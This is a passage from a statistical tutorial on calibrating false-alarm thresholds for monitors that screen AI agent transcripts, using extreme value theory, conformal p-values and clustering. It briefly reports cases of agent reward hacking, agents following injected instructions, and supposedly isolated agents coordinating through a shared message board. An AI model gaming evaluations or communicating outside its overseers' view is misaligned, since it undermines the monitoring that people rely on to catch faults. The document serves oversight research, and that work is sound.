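With a million records and α = 5%, this is 13.8 + 3.0 = 16.8. A record therefore has to score about 17 times the average. The cost of screening more records varies greatly with the tail:

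| Distribution of ordinary scores | Threshold for a million records | Threshold for a hundred million records |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 5.3 | 6.1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 16.8 | 21.4 |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom, not rescaled | 45 | 114 |

When the number of records grows a hundredfold, the threshold rises by 15% under the Gaussian but becomes 2.5 times as high under the t distribution. With the t distribution, a slightly better score is therefore no longer enough to offset that much growth in the log.

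This method fails when the operator picks the wrong family of distributions, and the data may not show which family is right. In *Heavy-Tailed Memory Traces in Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Song and Cai (2026) counted how often agents returned to each state stored in memory. The counts mostly fitted a log-normal distribution when the agents moved at random, but they fitted a power law with a cut-off at high values when a language model chose the moves. Although Song and Cai analysed only tails with at least 100 observations, they described the results as compatible with a distribution, not as proof of it.

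The power law and the log-normal give very different thresholds beyond the range of the data. A power law drawn through TraceLab's 90th and 99th percentiles puts one session in 1,000 above about 11,700 tool calls, while the log-normal curve puts one in 1,000 above 4,400. At one session in 20 million, the Bonferroni level for a million records, the thresholds are about 98 million and 186,000 calls, respectively. TraceLab's 99th percentile is estimated from its 43 longest sessions.

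### Fitting the null to the bulk of the scores

Sometimes the scores are roughly Gaussian but have the wrong centre or spread. The statistician Bradley Efron proposed estimating both from the screen's own scores, on the assumption that most of them are ordinary. He called the result the empirical null, as opposed to the theoretical null with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The corrected score is

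z = (x − μ₀) / σ₀

One way to estimate μ₀ and σ₀ is to draw a histogram of the scores and fit a parabola to the logarithms of the bar heights near the middle. The logarithm of a Gaussian curve is a parabola, so the position of the fitted peak gives μ₀ and the curvature gives σ₀. Anomalies in the tail have little influence on either estimate.

Suppose a change in the scoring program widens the spread of ordinary z-scores from 1 to 1.2. At the old threshold of 5.26, the screen would raise about 5.9 false alarms per million instead of 0.07. The empirical null accounts for the wider spread and in effect raises the threshold to 6.31. *Size, power and false discovery rates* (2007) gives an example from HIV research in which the central histogram did not match the theoretical curve.

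That paper also uses the null to estimate the local false discovery rate, which is the probability that a record with a particular score is ordinary:

local false discovery rate at z = p₀ f₀(z) / f(z)

Here p₀ is the share of ordinary records, f₀ is the density of their scores and f is the density of all scores. The calculation needs at least hundreds of scores, but they don't have to be independent. This rate is more informative for a reviewer than an average over the whole list of flags, because it separates borderline flags from obvious ones.

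All of this works only if the tail of f₀ is right. As *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors* (2025) points out, Efron's empirical null is still Gaussian, with only its mean and variance adjusted. If the scores follow the unrescaled t distribution, a Gaussian fitted to the middle half of them has a standard deviation of 1.08. The screen then raises about 1,190 false alarms per million, compared with 1,650 before the correction. Ordinary standardisation would raise only about 530, because it uses the standard deviation of all the scores, including those in the tail.

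Agent logs can also develop a heavier tail while their centre stays the same. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. An operator who refitted the empirical null every week would have seen almost no change in μ₀ or σ₀ while the longest ordinary runs nearly doubled.

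### Exact tails for counts

For counts of rare events, such as denied permissions, the operator can often calculate the tail exactly. If the events occur independently at a constant rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution with some mean λ:

P(count = k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

Suppose the number of denied permissions in an ordinary transcript follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2. The standard deviation is then √2, and a Gaussian threshold at the Bonferroni level of 5.33 standard deviations above the mean would flag transcripts with 10 or more denials. Under the exact distribution, about 46 ordinary transcripts in a million reach 10. The lowest threshold that keeps the expected number of false alarms per million within 0.05 is 14, which gives 0.03, while a threshold of 13 gives 0.21. Because counts are whole numbers, the operator usually has to accept a threshold somewhat stricter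 than intended.

The Poisson distribution fails when the rate differs between transcripts, for instance because some projects have stricter permissions. The counts then vary more than the formula allows. A common replacement is the negative binomial distribution, which adds a second parameter for the extra variation. If the mean is still 2 but the variance is 4 instead of 2, the probability of k or more denied permissions is

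(k + 2) / 2^(k+1)

The Poisson threshold of 14 would now raise about 490 false alarms per million, and the correct threshold is 29. An operator can catch this mistake by comparing the variance with the mean, since the two are equal for Poisson counts. Tool calls would fail this test. Their mean in TraceLab is 101 and their 99th percentile is 1,438, while a Poisson distribution with the same mean has a 99th percentile of about 125.

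### Peaks over threshold

Extreme value theory can estimate the tail without assuming a distribution for all the scores. *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) traces its development to the North Sea flood of 1953, which killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands. Engineers needed a dike height that waves would almost never exceed. They could not calculate it from past records alone, because any wave higher than those on record would appear to have zero probability.

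The peaks-over-threshold method ignores everything except the highest scores:

1. Take n ordinary records and choose a high level t, such as the 98th percentile. Let N be the number of records above it.
2. Subtract t from each of those N scores to get its excess, y.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses. Its formula is P(excess > y) = (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ), where σ is the scale and γ is the shape.
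4. Choose a false-positive rate q and calculate the threshold, z = t + (σ/γ) × ((qn/N)^(−γ) − 1).

The last formula multiplies two probabilities. An ordinary record exceeds t with probability N/n, and a record above t exceeds z with the probability given in step 3. Setting the product equal to q and solving for z gives the threshold.

A theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan justifies step 3. For nearly all common continuous distributions, the excesses over a level approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the level rises, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. The shape γ depends on the tail. A positive γ means a power-law tail, such as that of Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, which has γ = 0.2. Exponential and Gaussian tails have γ = 0, and the threshold then simplifies to t + σ log(N/(qn)). A negative γ means that the scores have an upper limit, as with the context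 that Codex rereads.

The theorem holds in the limit as the level t rises, so t should be as high as possible, but a higher t leaves fewer excesses to fit. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance. If t is too low, ordinary mid-range scores distort the fit, and if it is too high, the estimates of γ and σ become erratic. Siffer and colleagues use the 98th percentile and say the exact choice matters little as long as t is high and below the final threshold. They also tried a graphical method for choosing t but found it less stable.

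This method works poorly for suspicion ratings from 1 to 10, because the excesses take only a few values and a smooth curve fitted to them has no meaning above 10.

### How far a fit can extrapolate

Suppose an operator has 10,000 ordinary transcripts, and 200 of them contain more than 200 tool calls. The fit gives σ = 60 and γ = 0.2. For a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, qn/N is 10/200, or 0.05, so the threshold is

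200 + (60/0.2) × (0.05^(−0.2) − 1) = 446 calls

About ten of the 10,000 transcripts should lie above 446, so the operator can check this result against the data. For one false alarm in 20 million, the same formula gives 3,859 calls. The log is far too small to check this second result, which depends almost entirely on γ and would be 974 calls if γ were 0.

The standard error of γ is approximately (1 + γ)/√N, which is 0.085 for 200 excesses, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.37. These are the thresholds at the two ends of that interval, with σ held at 60:

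| False-positive rate | Threshold at γ = 0.2 | Range from 10,000 records | Range from 100,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 446 | 389–527 | 426–469 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,272 | 720–2,684 | 1,039–1,585 |
| 1 in 20 million | 3,859 | 1,171–18,445 | 2,510–6,162 |

In a real fit, a higher γ goes with a lower σ, which narrows these ranges somewhat. The operator in this example still doesn't know whether a family-wise limit of 5% on a million transcripts requires a threshold near 1,200 calls or near 18,000. A threshold that is too low might cause hundreds of false alarms, and one that is too high would miss almost every fault. With only 1,000 reference transcripts, there would be about 20 excesses, and the range would run from about 380 calls to nearly a million.

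Peaks over threshold is therefore most useful for moderate false-positive rates, slightly lower than the data can show directly. A team with time to read a few hundred flags can work at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and may get a usable threshold from ten or twenty thousand ordinary records. Thresholds based on a record's rank among reference scores do not require an assumption about the tail's shape, but they cannot extrapolate beyond those scores.

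### The streaming version

Siffer and colleagues adapted the method to scores that arrive one at a time. Their algorithm, SPOT (Streaming Peaks-Over-Threshold), fits the tail to an initial batch of about 1,000 scores and then treats each new score in one of three ways:

- If it is above the threshold z, the algorithm flags it and leaves it out of the fit.
- If it lies between t and z, the algorithm adds it to the excesses, refits the distribution and updates z.
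- If it is below t, the algorithm only adds one to the total count.

The program needs to store only the excesses, about 2% of the scores. On a laptop it handled more than 1,000 scores a second. According to *A Survey of Time Series Anomaly Detection Methods in the AIOps Domain* (2023), which covers the monitoring of computer systems, SPOT was the first method to use extreme value theory to detect anomalies in single time series. The survey also mentions a later variant that uses a different fitting method and is four to six times as efficient.

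Leaving flagged scores out of the fit protects it from anomalies, but also removes ordinary scores that happened to be extreme. With t at the 98th percentile and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, about one in 20 ordinary excesses lies above z, and these are the most informative about γ. If the first threshold is too low, the algorithm keeps excluding the high scores that would have corrected it.

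Siffer and colleagues first tested SPOT on artificial Gaussian scores. For each of five initial batch sizes, they ran it 100 times on 15,000 independent values, with a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, and compared its threshold with the correct value of 3.09. The average error in the threshold shrank as more scores arrived, and the initial batch size made little difference by the end. But a small error in the threshold causes a proportionally larger error in the false-positive rate. A threshold 5% too low would raise about 66% more false alarms. The test also didn't cover heavy tails, and its false-positive rate was thousands of times higher than the Bonferroni level for a million records.

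The second test used real network traffic. An attacker looking for open ports sends many SYN packets, which request a connection, so the program calculated the share of SYN packets in every 50-millisecond window. SPOT learned from 1,000 windows on one day in August 2012 and ran on the next day's traffic with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000. Flagging all the traffic in the windows above the threshold caught 86% of the malicious connections and just under 4% of the harmless ones. The 4% is consistent with the 1 in 10,000 because that rate applies to windows, and a correctly flagged window may also contain harmless connections. Similarly, an operator who set a threshold for hours of agent activity and sent reviewers every transcript from a flagged hour would send them harmless transcripts even from correctly flagged hours.

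SPOT assumes that the distribution of ordinary scores stays the same. For scores that drift, Siffer and colleagues propose DSPOT, which subtracts the average of the last d unflagged scores before applying the algorithm. DSPOT still assumes that the differences from this average have a constant distribution. In a test on satellite measurements of a magnetic field, the signal had upward peaks for the first 8,000 minutes and mostly downward ones afterwards. The upper threshold stayed too high because the algorithm kept all the earlier peaks. Keeping only the most recent ones would fix this but make the fit less certain. Both versions also assume that scores are independent, which is false when extremes arrive in clusters. The same team later built a network intrusion detector, which they say can detect real attacks (Siffer, Termier and colleagues, 2020, *Netspot*).

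Later work has not always preserved the link between SPOT's threshold and its stated false-positive rate. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) runs SPOT on its anomaly scores and then multiplies the threshold by another factor. This may improve detection, but unless the factor is 1, the false-positive rate given to SPOT no longer applies to the new threshold.

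A count of flags can prove little, as an example from astronomy shows. *A Statistical-AI Framework for Detecting Transient Flares in SDSS Stripe 82* (2026) looked for sudden flares in 9,104 quasars. It fitted a generalised Pareto distribution to the scores above the 95th percentile and chose a false-alarm probability of 1%, which gave a threshold of 3.73 standard deviations. The method flagged 92 quasars, almost exactly 1% of the sample. It would have flagged about that many even if none had flared, because the threshold was set from the same scores it was applied to. Only a closer look at the 92 could show whether any of them had flared.

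## Thresholds set from reference logs

An operator who has a large log of ordinary records can set a threshold without assuming any shape for the tail. Each new record's score is compared with the scores of a reference set, a collection of logged records that the operator takes to be ordinary. With m reference scores, the conformal p-value of a new record is

p = (1 + number of reference scores at least as high) / (m + 1)

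Suppose the reference set has 9,999 transcripts, and four of them contain at least as many tool calls as the new one. The new transcript's p-value is then 5/10,000, or 0.0005. The operator can use this number like any other p-value, with a fixed false-positive rate, Bonferroni's rule or the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

### Why a rank is enough

The p-value is valid if an ordinary new record is exchangeable with the reference records, meaning that every ordering of their scores is equally likely. In a combined ranking of the 9,999 reference scores and the new score, an ordinary new record is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10,000. Its chance of being in the top five is 5/10,000, which equals the p-value of a record in fifth place.

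The 1 in the numerator counts the new record itself. Without it, a record that scores higher than every reference record would have a p-value of zero, even though one ordinary record in 10,000 scores that high by chance.

This argument uses only the order of the scores. Taking logarithms or stretching the tail doesn't change their ranks, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 gives about 100 false alarms per million ordinary records whether the scores are Gaussian or follow a power law. The limit holds even for a useless score, although the screen then catches hardly any bad records. The limit also holds when scores are tied, because ties can only raise a p-value.

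Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the method needs only exchangeability, which is a weaker condition than requiring independent records from one unchanging distribution. Exchangeability fails if, for example, an agent's runs get longer every week, because the newest run is then more likely than the others to rank first in length.

### One reference set for many records

A screen compares all its new records with the same reference set, so their p-values are not independent. If the reference scores happen to be low, every new p-value is a little too small. Bates, Candès and colleagues show in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2022) that the p-values of any two ordinary records have a correlation of 1/(m + 2), where m is the number of reference records. With 9,999 reference records, the correlation is only about 0.0001, but it affects every such pair in the screen.

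Tests that pool many p-values can fail when those p-values share a reference set. Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the p-values to test whether a batch contains any anomalies. Bates and colleagues calculate that with three times as many new records as reference records, a Fisher test at the 5% level gives a false alert 20.5% of the time. Higher criticism also pools p-values, so an operator who uses it with a shared reference set should account for the sharing when simulating its null distribution.

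Bates and colleagues prove that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still keeps its FDR limit if the ordinary records are independent of one another, because the shared reference set then creates only a kind of positive dependence under which the limit holds. Bonferroni's rule also remains valid.

### How many reference records a screen needs

With m reference runs, no conformal p-value can be smaller than 1/(m + 1), however extreme the record. A run with a million tool calls gets the same p-value as one that barely exceeds the longest reference run. A screen with a strict threshold therefore needs a large reference set before it can flag anything.

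With a million records and a family-wise error rate of 5%, Bonferroni's rule flags records with p-values up to 1 in 20 million, which requires about 20 million reference records. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure needs fewer if the log contains several clear anomalies. At an FDR of 10%, its limit for the 100th smallest p-value is 100 × 0.1/1,000,000, or 1 in 100,000. If 100 records score above the whole reference set, about 100,000 reference records are enough to flag them.

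| Rule for a screen of a million records | p-value needed | Reference records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, 1,000 records stand out | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, 100 records stand out | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10%, 10 records stand out | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
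| Bonferroni at 5% | 1 in 20,000,000 | 20,000,000 |

These are minimum sizes. In the earlier example, 100 of a million transcripts are bad and their scores are 5 standard deviations higher. With 100,000 ordinary reference records, about 74 of the bad transcripts and 7 ordinary ones would typically score above the highest reference score. The procedure needs 100 transcripts above that score to flag any, so it would usually flag nothing. With 200,000 reference records, it needs only 50 and would usually flag about 70 of the bad transcripts.

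Public collections of agent logs are much too small to set thresholds for a large screen. With TraceLab's 4,265 coding sessions as the reference, the smallest possible p-value is 0.00023. In a screen of a million sessions at an FDR of 10%, about 2,300 would have to score as more anomalous than every TraceLab session before the procedure flagged any. An operator with so few reference records has to accept a higher false-positive rate or fit a curve to the tail of the reference scores and risk extrapolation errors.

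### Luck in the reference set

The conformal guarantee is an average over the reference sets that the operator might have collected. The operator has only one, and its highest scores may be unusually low or high. If the screen flags records that score above the tenth-highest of m reference scores, the target false-positive rate is 10/(m + 1). The realised rate follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and m − 9, and its standard deviation is about 32% of the target.

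The table shows how this affects a screen of a million ordinary records with a target false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, or 100 expected false alarms.

| Reference records | Cut-off | False alarms to expect, for 95% of reference sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | highest score | 3 to 369 |
| 100,000 | 10th-highest score | 48 to 171 |
| 1,000,000 | 100th-highest score | 81 to 121 |
| 10,000,000 | 1,000th-highest score | 94 to 106 |

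This error does not average out over time. A team with an unlucky set of 100,000 reference logs might read 170 false alarms every night until it replaces the set.

Bates and colleagues therefore adjust the p-values so that they are valid for, say, 90% of reference sets:

1. Simulate many sets of m random numbers between 0 and 1, and sort each set from smallest to largest. The i-th smallest number represents the true probability that an ordinary record beats the i-th highest reference score.
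2. Find a ceiling for each position such that 90% of the simulated sets stay below the ceiling at every position.
3. Replace each p-value of i/(m + 1) with the ceiling for position i.

With 1,000 reference records, one version of the adjustment raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046 and raises another from 0.025 to 0.038. It also multiplies the smallest p-value by about 4.6 in larger reference sets, so the minimum sizes in the earlier table grow by about the same factor.

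This adjustment reduces detection much more on some datasets than on others. Bates and colleagues tested it on public datasets with up to 2,000 reference records and an FDR limit of 20%. For card fraud, the unadjusted method had an average FDR of 19.1%, but for the worst tenth of reference sets it was 22.8% or more. The adjustment lowered that figure to 20.2% and reduced the share of frauds caught from 68% to 61%. On a dataset of handwritten digits, it lowered the corresponding figure from 26.6% to 17.3%, but the share of outliers caught fell from 42% to 10%.

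An operator who needs only one threshold can use a simpler check, with the same arithmetic as for the random sample of transcripts. If the threshold is the highest of the independent reference scores, the operator needs 59 reference records to be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is at most 5%, and about 30,000 to be equally confident that it is at most 1 in 10,000.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, applied this check to monitors that read a language-model agent's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. In a test of browser agents, only 23 independent task templates were available for setting the threshold, too few for a false-positive limit of either 5% or 10%. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, which Gao counts as a failure to find a threshold, not as a false-positive rate of zero. The runs contained far more than 23 actions,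 but repeated actions and attempts on one task do not count as independent reference records.

### Undetected anomalies in the reference set

Reference logs usually come from the same service as the new ones, so they probably contain the same faults. If 100 in every million transcripts are bad, a reference set of a million contains about 100 bad ones, so new bad transcripts don't look unusual by comparison. Because the reference and new logs have the same distribution, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure at 10% will flag nothing in at least nine screens out of ten.

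It is tempting to delete the highest reference scores without reading them, but some of these belong to ordinary records. Among the 100 highest in this example, about 19 do. Deleting them makes the ordinary tail look shorter than it is, and new ordinary records with high scores get p-values that are too small. These are typical results for a screen of a million new transcripts, 100 of them bad:

| Reference set of a million transcripts | Bad transcripts caught | False alarms |
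|---|---|---|
| No bad transcripts | 75 | 7 |
| 100 bad transcripts | usually 0 | usually 0 |
| 100 bad, then the 100 highest scores deleted unread | 83 | 27 |
| 100 bad, then the 200 highest read and only bad ones removed | 75 | 7 |

The small team in the earlier example can read 200 transcripts in a day, and removing the bad ones restores nearly all of the screen's power. The bad transcripts that remain in the reference set score too low to affect the threshold. This cleaning matters less for a looser screen. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, leaving all 100 bad transcripts in the reference set would reduce the number caught only from about 90 to 81.

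Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found the same pattern on six image datasets. With a target false-positive rate of 1% and a reference set containing 3% outliers, the actual rate was only 0.5%, and a clean set would have caught 55% more outliers. Deleting the records with the top 3% of scores without checking them raised the false-positive rate to 2.7%. Labelling the 50 highest-scoring records and removing only the real outliers gave a rate of 1.0% and caught 52% more outliers than the uncleaned set. When they instead labelled 50 randomly chosen records to build a small clean set, the screen caught nothing, because the smallest possible p-value from 50 records is about 2%, above the 1% target.

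Contamination can also raise the false-positive rate if the anomalies in the reference set have low scores. In a screen for long runs, these might be runs that crashed at the start. The effect is small unless there are very many such anomalies. Bashari and colleagues prove a bound which implies that, even if these runs made up 5% of the reference set, the false-positive rate could rise from a target of 1% to only about 1.05%.

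### Reference logs from other tasks or models

A mismatch between the reference logs and the new ones can push the false-positive rate well above its calculated limit. Gao set a threshold for detecting when an agent was about to follow a malicious instruction, using 100 ordinary cases from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection. The calculation gave 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was at most 8.9%. On 75 ordinary cases from new user tasks, the monitor flagged 14, or 18.7%, although the agent and the code had not changed. Gao calculates that a result this bad would have a probability of about 0.2% if the old and new cases had the same distribution, so an unlucky reference set is an unlikely explanation.

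An overall false-alarm rate can also hide a mismatch in one part of the log. In the same test, a monitor that used only the visible text raised two false alarms at its stricter setting (2.7% of the ordinary cases), both among the 14 cases that involved the chat program Slack. Two alarms are weak evidence. But an operator who wants to limit false alarms for each kind of task needs a separate reference set for each, and the minimum sizes apply to every set.

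*GridAnchor* (2026) screens the claims of AI agents that manage energy systems. It computes conformal p-values within classes of claims, then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The paper says that exchangeability can fail with the seasons or after someone changes an agent, and it treats its guarantee on the false discovery rate as a design rationale that still needs checking against data.

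If only the mix of tasks has changed, the operator can correct for it with weights. Suppose the reference set contains 9,900 bug fixes and 100 database moves, but 10% of this week's runs are database moves. With the tool-call counts from the earlier example, a screen with a 1% limit would flag nearly every database move, and its false-positive rate would be almost 10%. The operator instead gives each record a weight equal to its task type's share of the new runs divided by its share of the reference set. That is 0.10/0.01 = 10 for a database move and 0.90/0.99 = 0.91 for a bug fix. The weighted conformal p-value is

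p = (weight of the new record + total weight of reference records scoring at least as high) / (weight of the new record + total weight of all reference records)

If a database move has 130 calls, and 31 of the reference moves and none of the bug fixes have at least that many, its unweighted p-value is 32/10,001, or 0.3%. Its weighted p-value is (10 + 310)/(10 + 10,000), or 3.2%, which is close to the true share of ordinary runs this week with at least 130 calls.

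Weighting makes the resolution limit stricter for the rarer task. No database move can have a p-value below 10/10,010, or about 1 in 1,000, even though the reference set has 10,000 records. Weighting also doesn't work when a new model does the same tasks differently, because the old logs contain no examples of its behaviour. The operator then has to collect new reference logs.

Lim (2026) proves in *Almost Controlled* that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can exceed its limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) when the p-values are weighted. This had been unclear, because weights can break the positive dependence that the procedure's guarantee relies on, yet the procedure had stayed within its limit in experiments. In one counterexample, with 80 reference records, 8 new records and a limit of 10%, the FDR is 11.4%. The largest weight in that example is 137 times the smallest.

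Lim also shows how bad the excess can get. With n new records, m reference records, an FDR limit of q and a ratio B between the largest and smallest weights, the worst relative excess grows roughly in proportion to

√(Bn / (mq))

as long as this number is small. In a log screen it usually isn't. With a million new records, a million reference records, q = 10% and the weights above, it is about 10, and Lim's upper bound is too high to be useful. The largest excess that Lim's numerical searches found was 51%, which would turn a limit of 10% into about 15%, and it required a weight ratio about ten times the size of the reference set.

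An operator who needs a proof can run the procedure at a lower level that Lim derives from n, m, q and B, or use Ying Jin and Emmanuel Candès's weighted conformalized selection, which has an exact guarantee. For most screens, wrong weights are probably a bigger risk than the excess Lim found.

### Tuning on the reference set

The reference scores must come from records that were not used to build the score. For example, if the score is the distance from a record's embedding to the nearest embedding in the reference set, every reference record scores zero because it is its own nearest neighbor. Almost every new record then gets the smallest possible p-value. Scoring with a model trained on the reference set causes a milder form of the same problem, because the model scores its training records as more normal than new ordinary records.

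The remedy is to split the ordinary logs into two parts, build the score on one and rank new records against the other. Bates and colleagues do this, as does *From Actions to Understanding* (2026), which applies conformal methods to language-model agents. A random split may not be enough if the same task appears in both parts. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in one published dataset also appeared in its training set.

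Using the reference set to choose between finished scoring methods also biases the threshold. An operator might try 20 wordings of a monitor's prompt, set each threshold at the tenth-highest reference score, and keep the wording that catches the most known bad transcripts. This favours wordings whose thresholds happened to be too low. The actual false-positive rate would typically be about 65% above the target if all 20 wordings were equally good, their errors were independent, and the operator ended up with the lowest threshold relative to its proper value. Gao avoids this by using separate tasks to build the monitor, set the threshold and test the result, and by running the final test only once.

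### Bounding the false share of one screen

Even with a clean and well-matched reference set, limiting the FDR does not bound the false discovery proportion of a single screen. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) derive an upper bound on that proportion in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*.

Suppose an operator has a million clean reference transcripts and flags every new transcript that scores above the tenth-highest of them. In the example with 100 bad transcripts, this flags about 77 bad ones and 10 ordinary ones. The number of false alarms varies from screen to screen, but its distribution depends only on the sizes of the reference and new sets, because flagging depends only on how the scores rank. With 90% probability there are at most 16 false alarms, so if the screen flags 87 transcripts, the operator can be 90% confident that no more than about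 18% of them are false alarms.

Song and colleagues extend this to all thresholds at once:

1. Draw random numbers in place of the reference scores and the new scores, and compute the conformal p-values. This imitates a screen in which every record is ordinary.
2. At each threshold t, compare the share of p-values at or below t with t itself, and divide the difference by √(t(1 − t)), as in higher criticism. Record the largest result over a chosen range of thresholds.
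3. Repeat this many times and take the value that 90% of the simulated screens stay below. It gives a ceiling on the share of ordinary records that could pass each threshold.
4. For the real screen, multiply the ceiling at the chosen threshold by the number of new records and divide by the number flagged.

The operator can look at the results before choosing a threshold, which the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does not allow. Song and colleagues simulated an analyst who first limited the share of false alarms among the selected records to 5%, then raised the limit in steps of 5 percentage points until at least 5% of all records were selected. The actual share of false alarms was higher than the analyst's final limit but stayed below the new bound.

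The bound held at every threshold in 96 of 100 simulated outlier screens and in 92 of 100 trials on drug data. Both results are consistent with the stated 90%. Song and colleagues note that a bound covering every threshold can be needlessly high at any particular one, and that it still requires exchangeability.

In their simulated screens, Song and colleagues used thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 in step 2. Below 0.01, the ceiling on false alarms stays at its value for 0.01, so in a screen of a million log records it would be more than 10,000 even at a threshold of 1 in 100,000. Before seeing the results, an operator would have to extend the range down to the p-values that the screen uses.

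## Dependence between records

False alarms often come in groups because records in an agent log can share a task, a prompt, a tool or a server. If a slow server doubles the length of one ordinary run, it probably also lengthens other runs that used it at the same time. Most of the calculations so far have treated ordinary records as independent. Dependence need not change the average number of false alarms, but it can make the number on any one night very hard to predict.

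### Where dependence comes from

Steps in a run depend on each other because each follows from the ones before it. An agent that hits a broken test may retry it for the next thirty steps, all with similar scores. A monitor that reads the last ten steps at each step increases this dependence, since consecutive readings share nine steps.

Repeated runs of one task share that task's defects. The Accio Team (2026), in *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work*, audited 4,352 agent runs for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without doing the task. The team confirmed a case only when it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. It confirmed four cases, all from repeated runs of the same task. If the log contained 272 tasks with 16 runs each, four randomly chosen runs would all belong to one task about once in 30 million draws. The team attributes these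 cases to exploitable defects in the task data and the evaluation software rather than to deliberate deception by the model.

This dependence affects what an operator can conclude about other logs. If the runs were independent, four cases in 4,352 would give a rate of 0.09%, with a 95% interval from about 0.03% to 0.24%. But the audit found only one defective task, and the 95% interval for a count of one is about 0.03 to 5.6, so a similar collection of tasks might contain no such defects or five of them.

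A change to a shared prompt or tool can affect many tasks at once. If a search tool starts returning errors, every agent that uses it may produce unusual records until someone fixes the tool.

Agents can also influence each other directly. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security test with agents it meant to keep isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 of them had shared a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents ran in separate sandboxes but used the same package repository, where they could see traces of each other's activity. In 9 of 30 randomly sampled runs, the agent had received assignments that led back to one other agent. Counting these runs as 1,200 independent observations would greatly overstate the evidence.

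The screen itself can add dependence, for example when it compares all new records with one reference set or when a monitor rescores a transcript each time it grows.

### Average counts and bursts

Calculating the expected number of false alarms and applying Bonferroni's rule both require valid p-values, but not independent records. Dependence can, however, change the variance of the number of false alarms. Owen (2005), in *Variance of the number of false discoveries*, shows that this effect is large in genetic studies and that the variance formula for independent tests is inadequate there.

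Suppose a million ordinary records, screened at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, come in 20,000 groups of 50 near-identical copies, such as repeated runs of a simple task. If all 50 copies in a group have practically the same score, either the whole group passes the threshold or none of it does.

| | Independent records | 20,000 groups of 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false alarms per night | 10 | 10 |
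| Standard deviation | 3.2 | 22 |
| Nights with no false alarms | 0.005% | 82% |
| Nights with 50 or more | practically none | 18% |

A team that planned for ten false alarms a night would get none on most nights and at least 50 on the others. A week of this log would also be too short to verify the false-positive rate, because about one week in four would have no false alarms.

The validity of the p-values can depend on whether the operator includes shared faults, such as outages, in the reference logs. Suppose that outages occur on one night in 100. If the reference logs include outages at that frequency, the p-values are right on average, but the false alarms may still all fall on the outage nights. A screen that averages 100 false alarms a night would then produce 10,000 on one night and none on the other 99. If the reference logs contain no outages, the p-values are wrong on outage nights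 and the average number of false alarms rises. Bonferroni's rule protects against the clustering of false alarms but not against wrong p-values.

### The extremal index

Leadbetter (1982), in *Extremes and Local Dependence in Stationary Sequences*, introduced a number that describes how strongly high scores cluster, the extremal index. Let τ be the expected number of records above a high threshold. If the records are independent, the chance that none of them passes is about e^(−τ). For many dependent series it is instead

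P(no record above the threshold) ≈ e^(−θτ)

where θ, the extremal index, lies between 0 and 1. Independent records have θ = 1. A smaller θ means that the same number of high scores falls into fewer clusters, which leaves more nights with none.

To see why 1/θ is the mean cluster size, Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some variations on the extremal index*, cut a series into blocks of r records and count every block with at least one high score as a cluster. A block contains r × P(score > u) high scores on average, where u is the threshold. Dividing by the chance that a block contains any gives the average number per cluster:

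1/θ ≈ r × P(score > u) / P(highest score in the block > u)

One example resembles a monitor with a short memory. Each score is the highest of three consecutive independent noise values, so one extreme noise value produces three high scores in a row, and the extremal index θ is 1/3. Under broad conditions, 1/θ is the average number of high scores in a cluster, though *On limiting cluster size distributions for processes of exceedances for stationary sequences* (2010) mentions a known counterexample.

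For the groups of 50 copies, θ is 1/50, or 0.02. With τ = 10, the formula gives e^(−0.2), or the 82% in the table. Bonferroni's rule at a nominal 5% sets τ to 0.05, which makes it much stricter here, with an actual chance of any false alarm of only about 0.1%. An operator who knew about the groups could set the threshold for 20,000 records instead of a million, lowering it from 5.33 standard deviations to 4.56. A bad record whose score is raised by 5 standard deviations would then have a 67% chance of being caught instead of 37%.

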